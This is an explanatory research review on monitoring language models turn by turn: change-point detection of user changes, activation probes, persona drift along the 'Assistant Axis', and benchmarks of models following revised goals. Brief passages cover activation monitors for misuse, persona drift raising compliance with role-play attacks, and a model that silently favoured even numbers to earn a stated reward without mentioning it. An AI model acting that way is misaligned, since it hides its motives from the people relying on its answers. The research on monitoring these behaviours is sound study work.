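A developer might want the software to detect a change of user and, for example, stop applying what it inferred about the previous one. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes methods for monitoring deployed models that come from change-point detection, a branch of statistics. These methods are designed to detect a shift in a stream of data quickly without raising too many false alarms.

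The standard rule, CUSUM, keeps a running score:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln(*p*₁(*x*ₜ) / *p*₀(*x*ₜ))).

Here *x*ₜ is the newest reading, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are its probabilities with and without a change. The alarm goes off when *S* reaches a threshold. In the illustration, each message that points to an adult adds ln 20, or about 3, and each message that points to a child subtracts the same amount, though the score never falls below zero. With a threshold of 2.5, the alarm goes off at the mother's first message, but it would also go off at any single message from the boy that happened to point to an adult. A threshold of 5 avoids that, but the alarm then doesn't go off until her second message.

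Every detection rule must trade fewer false alarms against a longer delay. If the rule is allowed one false alarm per *γ* messages on average, and each message after the change supplies *D* units of evidence on average, the delay is at least about ln *γ* / *D* for large *γ*. With one false alarm per 1,000 messages and *D* = 3, the minimum delay is ln 1,000 / 3, or about 2.3 messages. A better probe raises *D* and so reduces the minimum delay.

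*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this theory to a different change, the point at which a model's answer begins to include made-up content. It tested detectors on 2,700 generated texts in which human annotators had marked the made-up passages. The detectors used features of the text and the model's output probabilities. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the changes, with a delay of 11 to 13 tokens for those they caught. Counting the misses as well, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. A short average delay therefore means little without the share of changes the detector missed, which the Llama experiment does not report.

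Itkin warns that a false-alarm rate per step can look much better than the rate per document. Likewise, a detector that gives a false alarm on 1% of messages will give at least one in about 18% of 20-message conversations in which the user doesn't change.

Real changes of user are probably uncommon, so even a good detector could raise mostly false alarms. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) set the threshold of an activation probe so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions, and the probe then detected 93.1% of harmful segments. Suppose a detector of user changes did as well, and that 20 of every 1,000 conversations changed users. It would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag 49 others, so nearly three in four alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if the assistant responds by asking who is there, but not if it discards everything the user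 has told it.

### Cases that would mislead a detector

**A parent asking on a child's behalf.** In the example where the new user introduces herself, a mother asks for dinosaur activities for a six-year-old. Her message uses much the same vocabulary as her son's. The Llama probe responds to such nouns, so if she had not introduced herself, it might have kept classifying the user as a child. A detector would then miss a real change of user. It might also wrongly report a change when a father who has been asking about mortgages asks about his daughter's homework.

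Experiments on how models distinguish between people give some reason to expect this mistake. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each with four sentences implying one of 15 traits. They trained probes to recover every character's trait while the model was processing later descriptions. The activations represented the current character's trait along one set of directions and the previous character's trait along another, and the two sets were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.11). A probe with one set of directions identified 29.7% of the traits and a probe with two sets identified 47.0%, compared with 6.7% for guessing.

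In a further test, the user and the assistant each described both themselves and invented characters. The model's representations of the self-descriptions were mostly identical to those of the other characters, and two larger models did not set them apart either. If that holds in ordinary conversations, a probe trained on users who talk about themselves may read the traits of whoever the text is currently about. The Rolls-Royce sentences are evidence against this, because the probe distinguished the user's own car from a friend's. Bogdan and Lindsey also presented the self-descriptions as moves in a game, so the model had little reason to treat them as facts about the person it was helping.

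After the mother takes over, the boy's age may still be available along the directions for the previous person. An ordinary probe would not register it there, so it could show a clean switch to "adult". The model used those directions to judge whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits, though not to answer simple questions such as which character was tall. The network might therefore still use the boy's age to compare him with his mother.

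Suppose a man pastes a text from his teenage daughter and asks what she means. While the network processes her words, the probe may well read "adolescent", and a detector that takes readings in the middle of a message would raise a false alarm. Taking the reading at the end, after the father's own question, should help. But if he only asks "thoughts?", most of the evidence in the message still comes from his daughter's words.

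**A passing joke.** Suppose an adult jokes that his mum says it's bedtime. With the groups in the illustration reversed, the observer starts out 98% sure that the user is an adult, and the joke points to a child by 20 to 1. If the observer assumes that users never change, the probability of "adult" falls to 0.71 and returns to 0.98 with the next ordinary message. If the observer allows a 5% chance of change, the probability falls to 0.41 and then recovers to 0.93. The allowance that removed the delay in the mother's case causes a false alarm here. Chen and colleagues found a parallel in tests of outputs, where a proposal can mislead models even after the user has rejected it.

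**The same person may bring a new goal.** Suppose the laptop buyer asks for help with a letter to his landlord, writing in the same style as before. An age probe's reading should not change, and a detector built on it would correctly signal no change of user, but the laptop requirements no longer apply. Detecting that requires a reading of the user's goal. A detector that only measured how far the activations had moved would react to the new topic, but it could not distinguish a new goal from a new person or an aside about the weather.

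*NeuroFilter* (2026) comes closest to such a detector. It subtracts the activations after the previous turn from those after the current one, and uses the difference to detect conversations that move towards a privacy violation over several harmless-looking messages. To adapt it to detect changes in users' goals, researchers would need labelled examples of those changes, alongside examples in which only the topic or the person changed.

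### Does the probe keep its meaning?

A series of readings is informative only if the probe measures the same thing at every turn. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a probe does not always do this. They trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. To make the probe more robust, they included training examples in which a user had told the model to give the opposite of every real answer.

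They then replayed conversations in which an assistant gradually adopts an unusual position, such as claiming to be conscious or describing the spiritual power of chakras. At each point they measured

margin = Σ [*φ*(*q*, true answer) − *φ*(*q*, false answer)],

where *φ* is the probe's score for a question *q* with a given answer. A positive margin means that the probe ranks the true answers higher. For general science questions, the margin stayed positive. For questions on the topic of the conversation it became negative, so the probe now scored the false answers as the more factual ones. The model's own answers also changed. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts only slipped from 99% to 95%.

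When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two assistants about whether they were conscious, the readings flipped back and forth as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect. The researchers think the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing rather than changing its underlying knowledge. They also found that pushing along the same direction could have opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation.

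They did not test user attributes, but the same problem could arise with them. When the request for a memo follows the story about the flying brontosaurus, the assistant's role changes from storyteller to office assistant. A probe trained on storytelling conversations with children might then shift because the assistant's role changed, not because its estimate of the user did. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed weaker flips, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Llama-3.2-3B is smaller still, so good behaviour from its age probe would be weak evidence about large assistants.

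Researchers could check for this by adding test messages with known authors at each turn and seeing whether the probe still classified them correctly. The test messages would need to be about the people and subjects in the conversation itself. In the Gemma experiment, the probe would have passed such a check on general science questions even though its readings on the conversation's own topic were reversed.

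### Turn-by-turn tracking of the assistant's persona

The best template for a larger study is *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which examines the assistant's own character. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer questions as themselves and in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the normal assistant to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual persona.

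They then generated 100 conversations, of up to 15 turns each, in each of four areas. They repeated the experiment with three different language models playing the user, in case the results depended on which one they used. After each turn, they averaged the activations over the assistant's reply and recorded the position. The assistants stayed near their usual persona in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

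To find out what drove the drift, the researchers used a separate language model to turn about 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers, then predicted the assistant's next position from them. The latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on the previous position.

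The figures are evidence against a simple running total, in which each message moves the persona a certain distance from its last position. In that case, the message would predict the movement well. The figures are weaker evidence that earlier turns don't matter. Successive messages in a conversation about grief resemble one another, so the latest one contains information about earlier ones, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that users' messages depend on the context. Sending an identical message at the end of different conversations would be a cleaner test of whether earlier turns matter.

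If the assistant's estimate of a user's age followed the latest message, it would update quickly when the mother took over, but it would also fade whenever the boy wrote only "why?". A study of user changes should therefore include uninformative messages and check whether the estimate persists through them.

Lu and colleagues also connected their readings to behaviour, which the age experiment did not. The further Qwen was from its usual persona after the first turn, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question in the second, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The researchers then kept the activations of two of the models from falling below a set position on the axis. This cut harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60%, with no loss on their tests of ability. A study of users could use a similar method by holding the inferred age at "child" after the mother takes over. If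 the answers continued to suit a child while an unedited model adapted, this would suggest that the updated age estimate normally changes the answers.

Such a study would also need what the Llama experiment lacked, most importantly conversations without a change and a text-only classifier trained on the same messages. It should ask questions at each turn that bring out the revealed belief, so that researchers can compare the answers with the internal reading. Lu and colleagues list simulated users as a limitation of their work and call for a study with people. A study of user changes would be fairly easy to arrange by having two people share a keyboard and record when they swap.

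### Following the user's goal

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have used a probe to track a user's goal as it changes. The closest work reads a goal at a single point. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studies what a sender meant by a message, as opposed to its literal wording, as a linear feature that affects the model's output. Its authors knew of no earlier work that had done this for a sender's goal. Holmov and colleagues read whether a user's intent is benign or adversarial, a very coarse description of a goal, and leave tracking over extended interactions to future work.

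Research on changing goals has mostly tested outputs. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) turns ordinary test problems into conversations in which the user reveals, revises or switches requirements, then scores the answers. Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also score answers. A wrong answer has at least two possible causes: the network may have failed to register the new goal, or it may have registered the goal but failed to act on it. A probe could help distinguish them.

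These tests already contain much of what a goal probe would need, because their scripts define what the user wants at every turn. In the conversations that Tack and colleagues generate, for example, a user may ask for a restaurant in New York and then change the location to Brooklyn. A probe trained to read the location the user currently wants should switch at that message. A simple rule that picks the last place mentioned would also switch there, so these conversations alone would not show that the network was tracking the goal.

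The shopping problem from Chen and colleagues can avoid this difficulty, because the user can accept or reject the same proposal. Suppose half the conversations start with four bags and include a proposal to change to two, while the other half start with two and include a proposal to change to four. The user accepts half the proposals in each group. Every conversation then mentions both numbers, and "yes" is equally common whether the final number is two or four. A classifier that adds up scores for separate words or phrases would be right only half the time, as would a rule that picked the last number mentioned. If a linear probe did much better on activations taken before the assistant replied, the network must have combined the proposal with the user's decision.

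## Do assistants follow a goal that the user has changed?

Researchers study this question by changing what a user wants during a conversation and then checking the model's final answer or action, not its activations.

Models that solve a task stated in one message often fail when the user arrives at the same task by changing the requirements several times. It is less clear how many of these failures come from the changes themselves, because changing the requirements also spreads them over many messages.

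### Building a conversation that ends in a known goal

To score an answer, researchers need to know what the user wants at the end. Zhang and colleagues build their benchmark, IntentFlux, from existing test problems that come with an automatic grader. They split a problem into separate requirements, write a history of edits that ends in exactly those requirements, and have a language model play the user. The original grader can then score the final answer. The edits use the add, delete and replace operations introduced earlier.

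An invented conversation about a small program shows how the edits work.

| What the user writes | Edit | Active requirements afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "I need a function that averages a list of temperatures." | starting goal | average |
| "Write it in JavaScript." | Add | average; JavaScript |
| "Skip any reading below −40." | Add | average; JavaScript; skip low readings |
| "Actually, make it Python." | Replace | average; Python; skip low readings |
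| "Leave the low readings in after all." | Delete | average; Python |
| "Round to one decimal place." | Add | average; Python; one decimal place |
| "OK, show me the code." | none | average; Python; one decimal place |

The last message doesn't repeat the requirements, so the model has to work them out. For the readings 10, 20 and −50, a correct program returns −6.7, while one that still skips the low reading returns 15.0 and fails.

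Zhang and colleagues use "variant" for a value that the user later replaces, like JavaScript here, and "decoy" for a constraint that the user later withdraws, like the rule about low readings. They keep a decoy only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict. They would discard this one if no test list contained a reading below −40, because a program that still applied the rule would pass.

### What happened to eight models

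The main IntentFlux test has 125 tasks in programming, school maths, database queries, describing tables in words, summarising and calling software functions. Each task has a clean version, which gives the final requirements in one message, and three versions with changes. The easy version allows up to one variant per requirement and one decoy, the medium version up to three of each, and the hard version up to five of each. Actual counts were lower because not every edit fits every task. In a larger set of 627 tasks, hard conversations averaged 2.2 variants, 2.5 decoys and 37 turns.

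The table gives the share of tasks on which each model earned full credit.

| Model | Clean | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
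| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave 74 fully correct answers when the user's goal stayed the same and 23 when it changed. The scores without changes look low mainly because 42 of the 125 tasks are summaries and table descriptions, for which full credit is almost impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full credit on those tasks, with or without changes. On the other 83 tasks, Gemini's success rate fell from 95% to 40% when the goal changed.

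Models may do worse in hard conversations simply because those conversations are long. To test this, Zhang and colleagues built a control with the same number of turns as the conversation with changes, in which the user gives all the final requirements in the first message and then only confirms that nothing has changed. Qwen3.5-122B's average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.778 on the single message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 in the conversations with changes. Length therefore explains only a small part of the loss.

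The control does not rule out gradual disclosure as a cause, because its user gives everything at once, whereas the user who changes requirements also adds some of them late. School maths is an exception to the overall result. Its score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 in the control and was no lower with changes. The researchers attribute the drop to committing to an answer too early. Comparisons within one experiment are safer than absolute scores, because Qwen's average at medium difficulty is 0.240 in one of the paper's experiments and 0.367 in another.

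Some failures had causes other than obeying an old requirement. The researchers inspected the outputs and found that models often did leave out what the user had deleted. In function calls, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong slot, as if someone asked to move a meeting to 3 p.m. had changed its length to three hours.

In another experiment, Qwen carried out tasks such as deliveries and travel bookings in a simulated environment. Its partial-credit score, which measures how much of each task it got right, was 0.697 when it got the final requirements directly and 0.594 when the simulated user changed the requirements along the way. When the user repeated the final requirements before the end, the score was 0.720, so the drop would not show up in a benchmark whose conversations end with such a recap. The changes did not affect the share of tasks with full credit, which was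 0.190 in all three cases.

### The proposal that the user rejects

IntentFlux mixes many edits in one conversation. Chen and colleagues change at most one requirement, which makes it easier to see what a single change does. Their benchmark, Intent-Eval, has 414 tasks in maths, programming, database queries and function calls, and a simulated user reveals each task piece by piece. In the shopping problem described earlier, the user has already said that a chef bought four bags of onions. The conversation then continues in one of four ways:

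- The user goes on to the remaining details.
- The user first asks two neutral questions, such as how the number of bags enters the calculation.
- The user suggests two bags and accepts the change.
- The user suggests two bags and rejects the change.

| How the model gets the task | Correct total | Mean accuracy, eight models |
|---|---|---|
| One message | $300 | 91.7% |
| Several messages, no event | $300 | 55.4% |
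| Several messages, neutral questions | $300 | 51.0% |
| Several messages, change accepted | $150 | 49.9% |
| Several messages, change rejected | $300 | 47.4% |

By far the largest loss, 36 points, occurs when the goal doesn't change. Part of it may come from the test's design. In database tasks, seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43% when the details came gradually, although they ranged from a small open model to Claude Sonnet 5. This suggests that something in the procedure capped their scores. Even so, the result suggests that changed requirements may not explain the whole fall in IntentFlux.

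A rejected proposal is more informative than an accepted one because it leaves the task unchanged. After an accepted change, a model has to replace a number and redo any calculation that used it, so an error could come from the extra work. If a model fails after a rejected proposal but succeeds without one, the proposal has affected its answer even though the user explicitly ruled it out. Chen and colleagues call this mentioned-as-in-effect confusion, in which the model treats a requirement as being in force because someone mentioned it.

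On average, a rejected proposal lowered accuracy by 8.1 points compared with no event. Two neutral questions lowered it by 4.4 points, so some of the drop would follow any interruption. The remaining 3.6 points are a better estimate of the harm done by mentioning the alternative. The effect of one proposal is modest, but it grows with repetition. In four open models with 7 to 26 billion parameters, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 for four rounds of neutral questions.

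The confusion can occur even within a single message. When the researchers added the proposal and its rejection to the end of a message containing the whole task, mean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.2%. Most of the drop came from the weaker models. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79% to 44% on database tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost about two percentage points across all tasks.

The wrong answers also fit this explanation. Across ten models, the researchers collected 748 cases in which a model answered correctly when no change was proposed but incorrectly after a rejected proposal. The rejected content appeared in 60% of those wrong answers. In the corresponding 649 errors after an accepted change, the old requirement appeared in 31%. For example, one problem asked how much more Jairus earns than Jenny for 20 tasks if he earns $0.80 per task and she earns $0.50. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus,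 then said the revision did not work. GPT-5.6-Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6.

The 60% figure probably overstates how often models used the rejected content. The check covers the whole response, including explanations and code comments, so a response that said "ignoring the suggested $0.90" and then made an arithmetic mistake would count toward the 60%. The researchers also do not report how often rejected content appeared in correct answers, which would show how much of the 60% is incidental.

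### Training models to follow the active requirements

Models do well when the task comes in one message, and Chen and colleagues use that ability to train them. Their method, Intent-OPSD, uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student gets the whole conversation, including rejected and superseded requirements. The teacher, which stays fixed, gets one message with only the active requirements. If the user rejected the change to two bags, the teacher's message gives the number as four.

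The student writes an answer, and both copies give their probabilities for each next token of it. Training reduces the average difference between them:

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ JS(*p*ₜ, *q*ₜ).

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at token *t*, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are equal. After training, the student takes only the conversation as input.

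Intent-OPSD raised the mean accuracy of four open models across the four kinds of conversation from 40.3% to 51.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers raised it to 47.4%. Intent-OPSD did best on function calls, where getting one value right can fix the answer, and helped least with code.

Rejected proposals remained difficult. Accuracy on them rose from 31.5% to 38.6%, slightly below the 39.1% reached with ordinary fine-tuning, and for Qwen3-8B on maths it fell from 38% to 23%. Much of the overall gain may therefore come from better handling of scattered information. *Found in Conversation* (2026), which used a model's own single-message behaviour in a similar way, supports this interpretation. It concluded that training can largely close the performance gap that appears when users reveal information gradually. Its conversations did not include the contradictory details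 that real users sometimes give.

### Correcting a detail and switching tasks

A user may also finish one task and move to a related one that keeps some of the old details. In July 2026, Tack and colleagues compared this kind of change with gradual disclosure and corrections. They applied each kind twice per conversation, first separately and then together. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy in per cent.

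| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Details corrected | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Corrections alone reduced performance only slightly. Task switches reduced it much more in maths and database queries, probably because the model has to drop the old question but keep the facts that still apply. The web research and software figures are noisier because they come from only 100 and 50 tasks. Oddly, gradual disclosure alone reduced performance in web research more than all three kinds of change together.

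The researchers also asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current goal after each turn of the maths conversations. A second model judged 96% of these statements correct in conversations with two corrections, and 82% in conversations with two task switches. To check the effect of conversation length separately, the researchers repeated turns without changing anything. GPT-5.1 scored 87.0% in four turns and 87.5% in seven, but 82.0% when the three additional turns contained further changes.

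These results seem to conflict with the steep drops in IntentFlux. Users in the July benchmark make two corrections, often introduced with phrases like "Wait, I need to correct that". A hard IntentFlux conversation contains several replaced and withdrawn requirements over dozens of turns. Most likely, strong models can follow a few clearly marked corrections but lose track as edits accumulate or the task itself changes. This explanation is inferred from comparing two different designs, because nobody has varied the number and clarity of edits separately on the same tasks.

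### Changes that the user does not announce

In all these tests, the user says what has changed. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) studies users who don't. Its benchmark, Drift-Bench++, has an agent shop online or handle retail and airline customer service. The opening request is faulty, for instance because it leaves out a requirement. The simulated user's goal may then change without the user fully announcing it, either as the user's patience runs down or because the agent's question makes the user reconsider. For example, a question about colour could lead a shopper to want a different colour.

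The user's patience is limited. Each question uses some of it and each rejected proposal uses more, so the agent cannot ask about everything.

The researchers ran the same tasks with goal changes switched off and on, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Tasks | Never asks: off | Never asks: on | Asks: off | Asks: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 61.6 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 54.8 |
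| Retail service | 73.4 | 49.9 | 86.9 | 67.6 |
| Airline service | 56.9 | 46.6 | 62.5 | 55.3 |

The changes lowered success in every setting, most of all in retail service. In 72% of the asking agent's retail failures, the outcome matched a goal that the user had since abandoned, compared with 41% in airline service and 8% in online shopping. Success fell somewhat less for an agent that also tracked the requirements explicitly. Stronger models did not solve the problem, as five models, including GPT-5.5, succeeded in 63 to 69% of the retail tasks when they asked without explicit tracking.

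These failures differ from treating a goal that was mentioned as the one in effect. If the user has changed their mind without saying so, the new goal is not in the conversation, and the agent cannot find it however well it reads the transcript. It has to suspect that its information is out of date and ask. Drift-Bench++ therefore tests how well agents check on a user's goal, as well as how well they follow it.

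### Where strong models already do well

Assistants get some of their best results in programming. In Intent-Eval, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at or above 85% in every kind of multi-message programming conversation. But these tasks change only the name of a function, so the model never has to rethink the program. Tack and colleagues' software repair tasks are harder because they come from real bug reports. With all three kinds of change, GPT-5.5 solved three fewer of the 50 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro one fewer and DeepSeek V3.2 the same number, but GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero. GPT-5.1 had used up its allowed tool calls, mostly on searching through files.

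However, assistants don't do well on every kind of coding task. In the larger IntentFlux set, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on competitive programming problems fell from 0.58 in the easy version to 0.27 in the hard one, the steepest decline of any task type.

Claude Sonnet 5 handles single changes well. Across all Intent-Eval tasks, it scored 61% with no event, 62% after an accepted change and 58% after a rejected one. Neutral questions lowered its accuracy more, to 54%, almost entirely because its programming score fell from 88% to 58%. It still sometimes used outdated values after a change. In one problem, the user raised a car payment from 20% to 21% of a salary, and Sonnet 5 calculated with 20%.

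In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 490 everyday scenarios. Each model passed 87 to 96% of the scenarios that required keeping track of stated constraints while the user introduced distractions. On scenarios labelled "Goal Shift", the models averaged only 25%, and the best, Kimi-K3, passed 54%.

The label is a little misleading, because a low score means that models followed the latest request too readily, which is nearly the opposite of sticking to an old goal. In these scenarios, the user moves on to practical details while an earlier decision is still unresolved, and the facts that have come up make the plan unworkable. The model passes if it returns to the decision and fails if it helps with the details. The scenarios test attention to the user's need more than to the user's stated goal.

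None of these benchmarks had tested the strongest models available in early December 2026. The results for Sonnet 5 and for software repair suggest that newer models will do better on single, clearly stated changes. It is less clear that they will do better on long series of edits or on silent changes.

### Do artificial users exaggerate the problem?

The conversations in these tests are often strange. In one, a user solving a maths problem suggests that the chef bought two bags of onions and asks whether "this alternative" makes sense, which few people would do. Intent-Eval's instructions for its simulated user describe someone "inherently lazy" who reveals at most one piece of the task at a time. By *DynaRev*'s higher standard, the first instruction should not feel artificially incomplete, and each later change should be one that a user might plausibly make.

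The benchmarks also contain many more changes than the ordinary conversations that Jin and colleagues collected, where about 4% of follow-ups retried or revised a request. IntentFlux can put several revisions into one conversation and keeps only decoys that would spoil the answer. Its scores estimate how often models fail under heavy revision, but they are weak evidence of how often users encounter such failures. Chen, Li and colleagues likewise describe *TurnFlow* as a stress test that does not estimate how common its situations are.

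Artificial wording is a weaker explanation for the differences between conditions. In Intent-Eval, the accepted and rejected proposals have the same wording, and the neutral questions are at least as odd as the proposals. The simulated users also rarely made errors. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the simulated users' messages, and 96% carried out the planned edit correctly.

Simulated users can also make a test too easy. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulations with about 1,000 real conversations and found that simulated users seldom reproduce the friction that real users cause, which could make evaluations too optimistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models that played the user in the same 165 customer service tasks. The models gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people, and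 more capable models were not necessarily more realistic. In TurnFlow, the tested models passed 43.5% of tests when a fixed script supplied the information, but 36.5% when a simulated user reacted to their answers.

The size and direction of the error depend on the simulator. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports a 61% success rate with human users on τ²-Bench, the customer service benchmark that also supplies the retail and airline tasks in Drift-Bench++. When GPT-5.4 Mini played the user, the rate was 70% with a plain set-up and 39% with a method called PPol. The simulated user's decision-making style matters as much. When Zhang, Chao and colleagues varied it on the same retail tasks, an agent that asked questions succeeded with 77% of dependent users and 41% of avoidant ones. A single success rate from one simulator therefore poorly predicts how an agent will do with real users.

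Users do change direction in real conversations. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), programmers stated what they intended to do before talking to an assistant. In the control group, only 38% of conversations kept to that intention throughout, and departures usually began with the second prompt. Many of these departures were natural follow-ups, such as asking what the generated code meant, so they are closer to new tasks than to withdrawn requirements. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, includes a session in which the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections.

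Zhang, Chao and colleagues analysed the largest body of real data, 16,596 sessions from a commercial agent platform. They counted a session only if two language models agreed, and found some mismatch between what the user had said and what the user wanted in 23.7% of sessions. The mismatched sessions took more tool calls and received lower quality scores. The 23.7% figure combines initial misunderstandings with later changes of mind, so it does not measure how often an agent ignored a change. To measure that, researchers would have to ask real users to record when they change their minds and then check whether the next answer reflects the change.

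## Do inferences about the user decide which subgoals the model pursues?

An assistant that plans a trip or repairs a program pursues subgoals, which are intermediate steps toward what it takes the user's goal to be. The benchmarks for changing goals mostly score the result, so they rarely show whether a model failed because it was still pursuing a subgoal of the old goal. They also don't show where the model's subgoals came from. For example, a model may look for a hotel near the opera because it has inferred that the user is on holiday, or only because "hotel" and "opera" appeared in the same message.

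### What a demonstration would need

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan four days in Vienna for under $1,500 and mentions that she loves opera. The assistant looks up flights and tickets and picks a hotel within walking distance of the opera house. Then she writes, "I have to be at the clinic at nine on Thursday, so that comes first now." She hasn't said that the trip is no longer a holiday, but a good travel agent would infer that it is now mainly medical and review the plan.

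| Subgoal | After the message about the clinic |
|---|---|
| Check that her passport is valid | Survives |
| Keep the total under $1,500 | Survives, since she hasn't withdrawn it |
| Find a flight | Survives, but the flight must now land by Wednesday |
| Buy opera tickets | Goes, unless she says she still wants them |
| Find a hotel near the opera house | Goes, because its only reason was the opera |
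| Find a hotel near the clinic | New |
| Find out which medical records to bring | New |

The hotel near the opera house is the easiest of these to overlook. She never asked for it, so nothing she writes withdraws it.

To show that the model's inference about her decides these subgoals, researchers would have to read the inferred purpose of the trip from the activations, using a probe that outperforms a text-only baseline. They would also have to read the subgoal, say "hotel near the clinic", before the model writes anything about hotels near clinics, because a later probe might only pick up the model's own words. Finally, they would edit the inferred purpose back to "holiday" while the conversation still mentioned the clinic. The subgoal should then change to a hotel near the opera, and the hotel search should change with it. The passport check should not change, and a random edit of the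 same size should have little effect.

The edit might also change the search without going through the subgoal. To check, researchers can repeat the edit while holding the activations for the subgoal at their unedited values. With invented numbers, suppose the model searches near the opera house in 2% of unedited runs, in 60% after the edit, and in 8% after the edit with the subgoal held fixed. Then

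total effect = 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58

effect that bypasses the subgoal = 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06,

and about nine-tenths of the effect passes through the subgoal. If the last figure had stayed near 60%, the inferred purpose would be affecting the search by another route, and the supposed subgoal would be a by-product.

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have done all of this, although several have done parts of it.

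### From an inference to a single choice

Holmov and colleagues found that the intent a model infers for its user predicts whether the model helps or declines (AUC 0.94) and has some causal influence on that choice. Helping or declining is a single decision, which a model can make without any intermediate aim. A subgoal lasts over several steps, may depend on other subgoals, and should be dropped when the reason for it no longer applies. In the Vienna case, an equivalent result would show that the inferred purpose affects whether the assistant agrees to plan the trip, but not whether it affects where the assistant looks for a hotel.

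The unexpected replies in Russian and other languages are slightly better evidence, because the inference about the user's native language lasted for some time before the reply. But the language of a reply is also a single choice, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not test whether editing the inferred language changed the reply.

The researchers did edit a different belief in this way. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then had a user ask for a random odd one. The model nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the written description of the activations at the end of the reward rule, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference at that token increased odd answers more than adding a random vector did. The model's belief about what earned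 a reward therefore influenced its choice of number. Researchers could try the same edit on "the user is on holiday", but they would need a longer task, because picking a number involves no visible chain of subgoals.

### Plans in the activations

Some of the clearest evidence that a language model can plan ahead comes from rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model answered with a line about a starving rabbit. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began its line, and that suppressing "rabbit" changed the output.

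Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test on Opus 4.6 by editing the description of its activations at the line break. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". About half the time the edit worked, and the model wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house", though some were clumsy, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it. For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this is not backward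 planning. A subgoal must also meet the backward condition, because it matters only if it changes the steps that lead up to it.

The researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word was "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably. When the researchers switched off the features for the planned word, the model chose "an" less often. When they multiplied those features by five in cases where a model had failed, "an" became more common, even in some of the smaller models.

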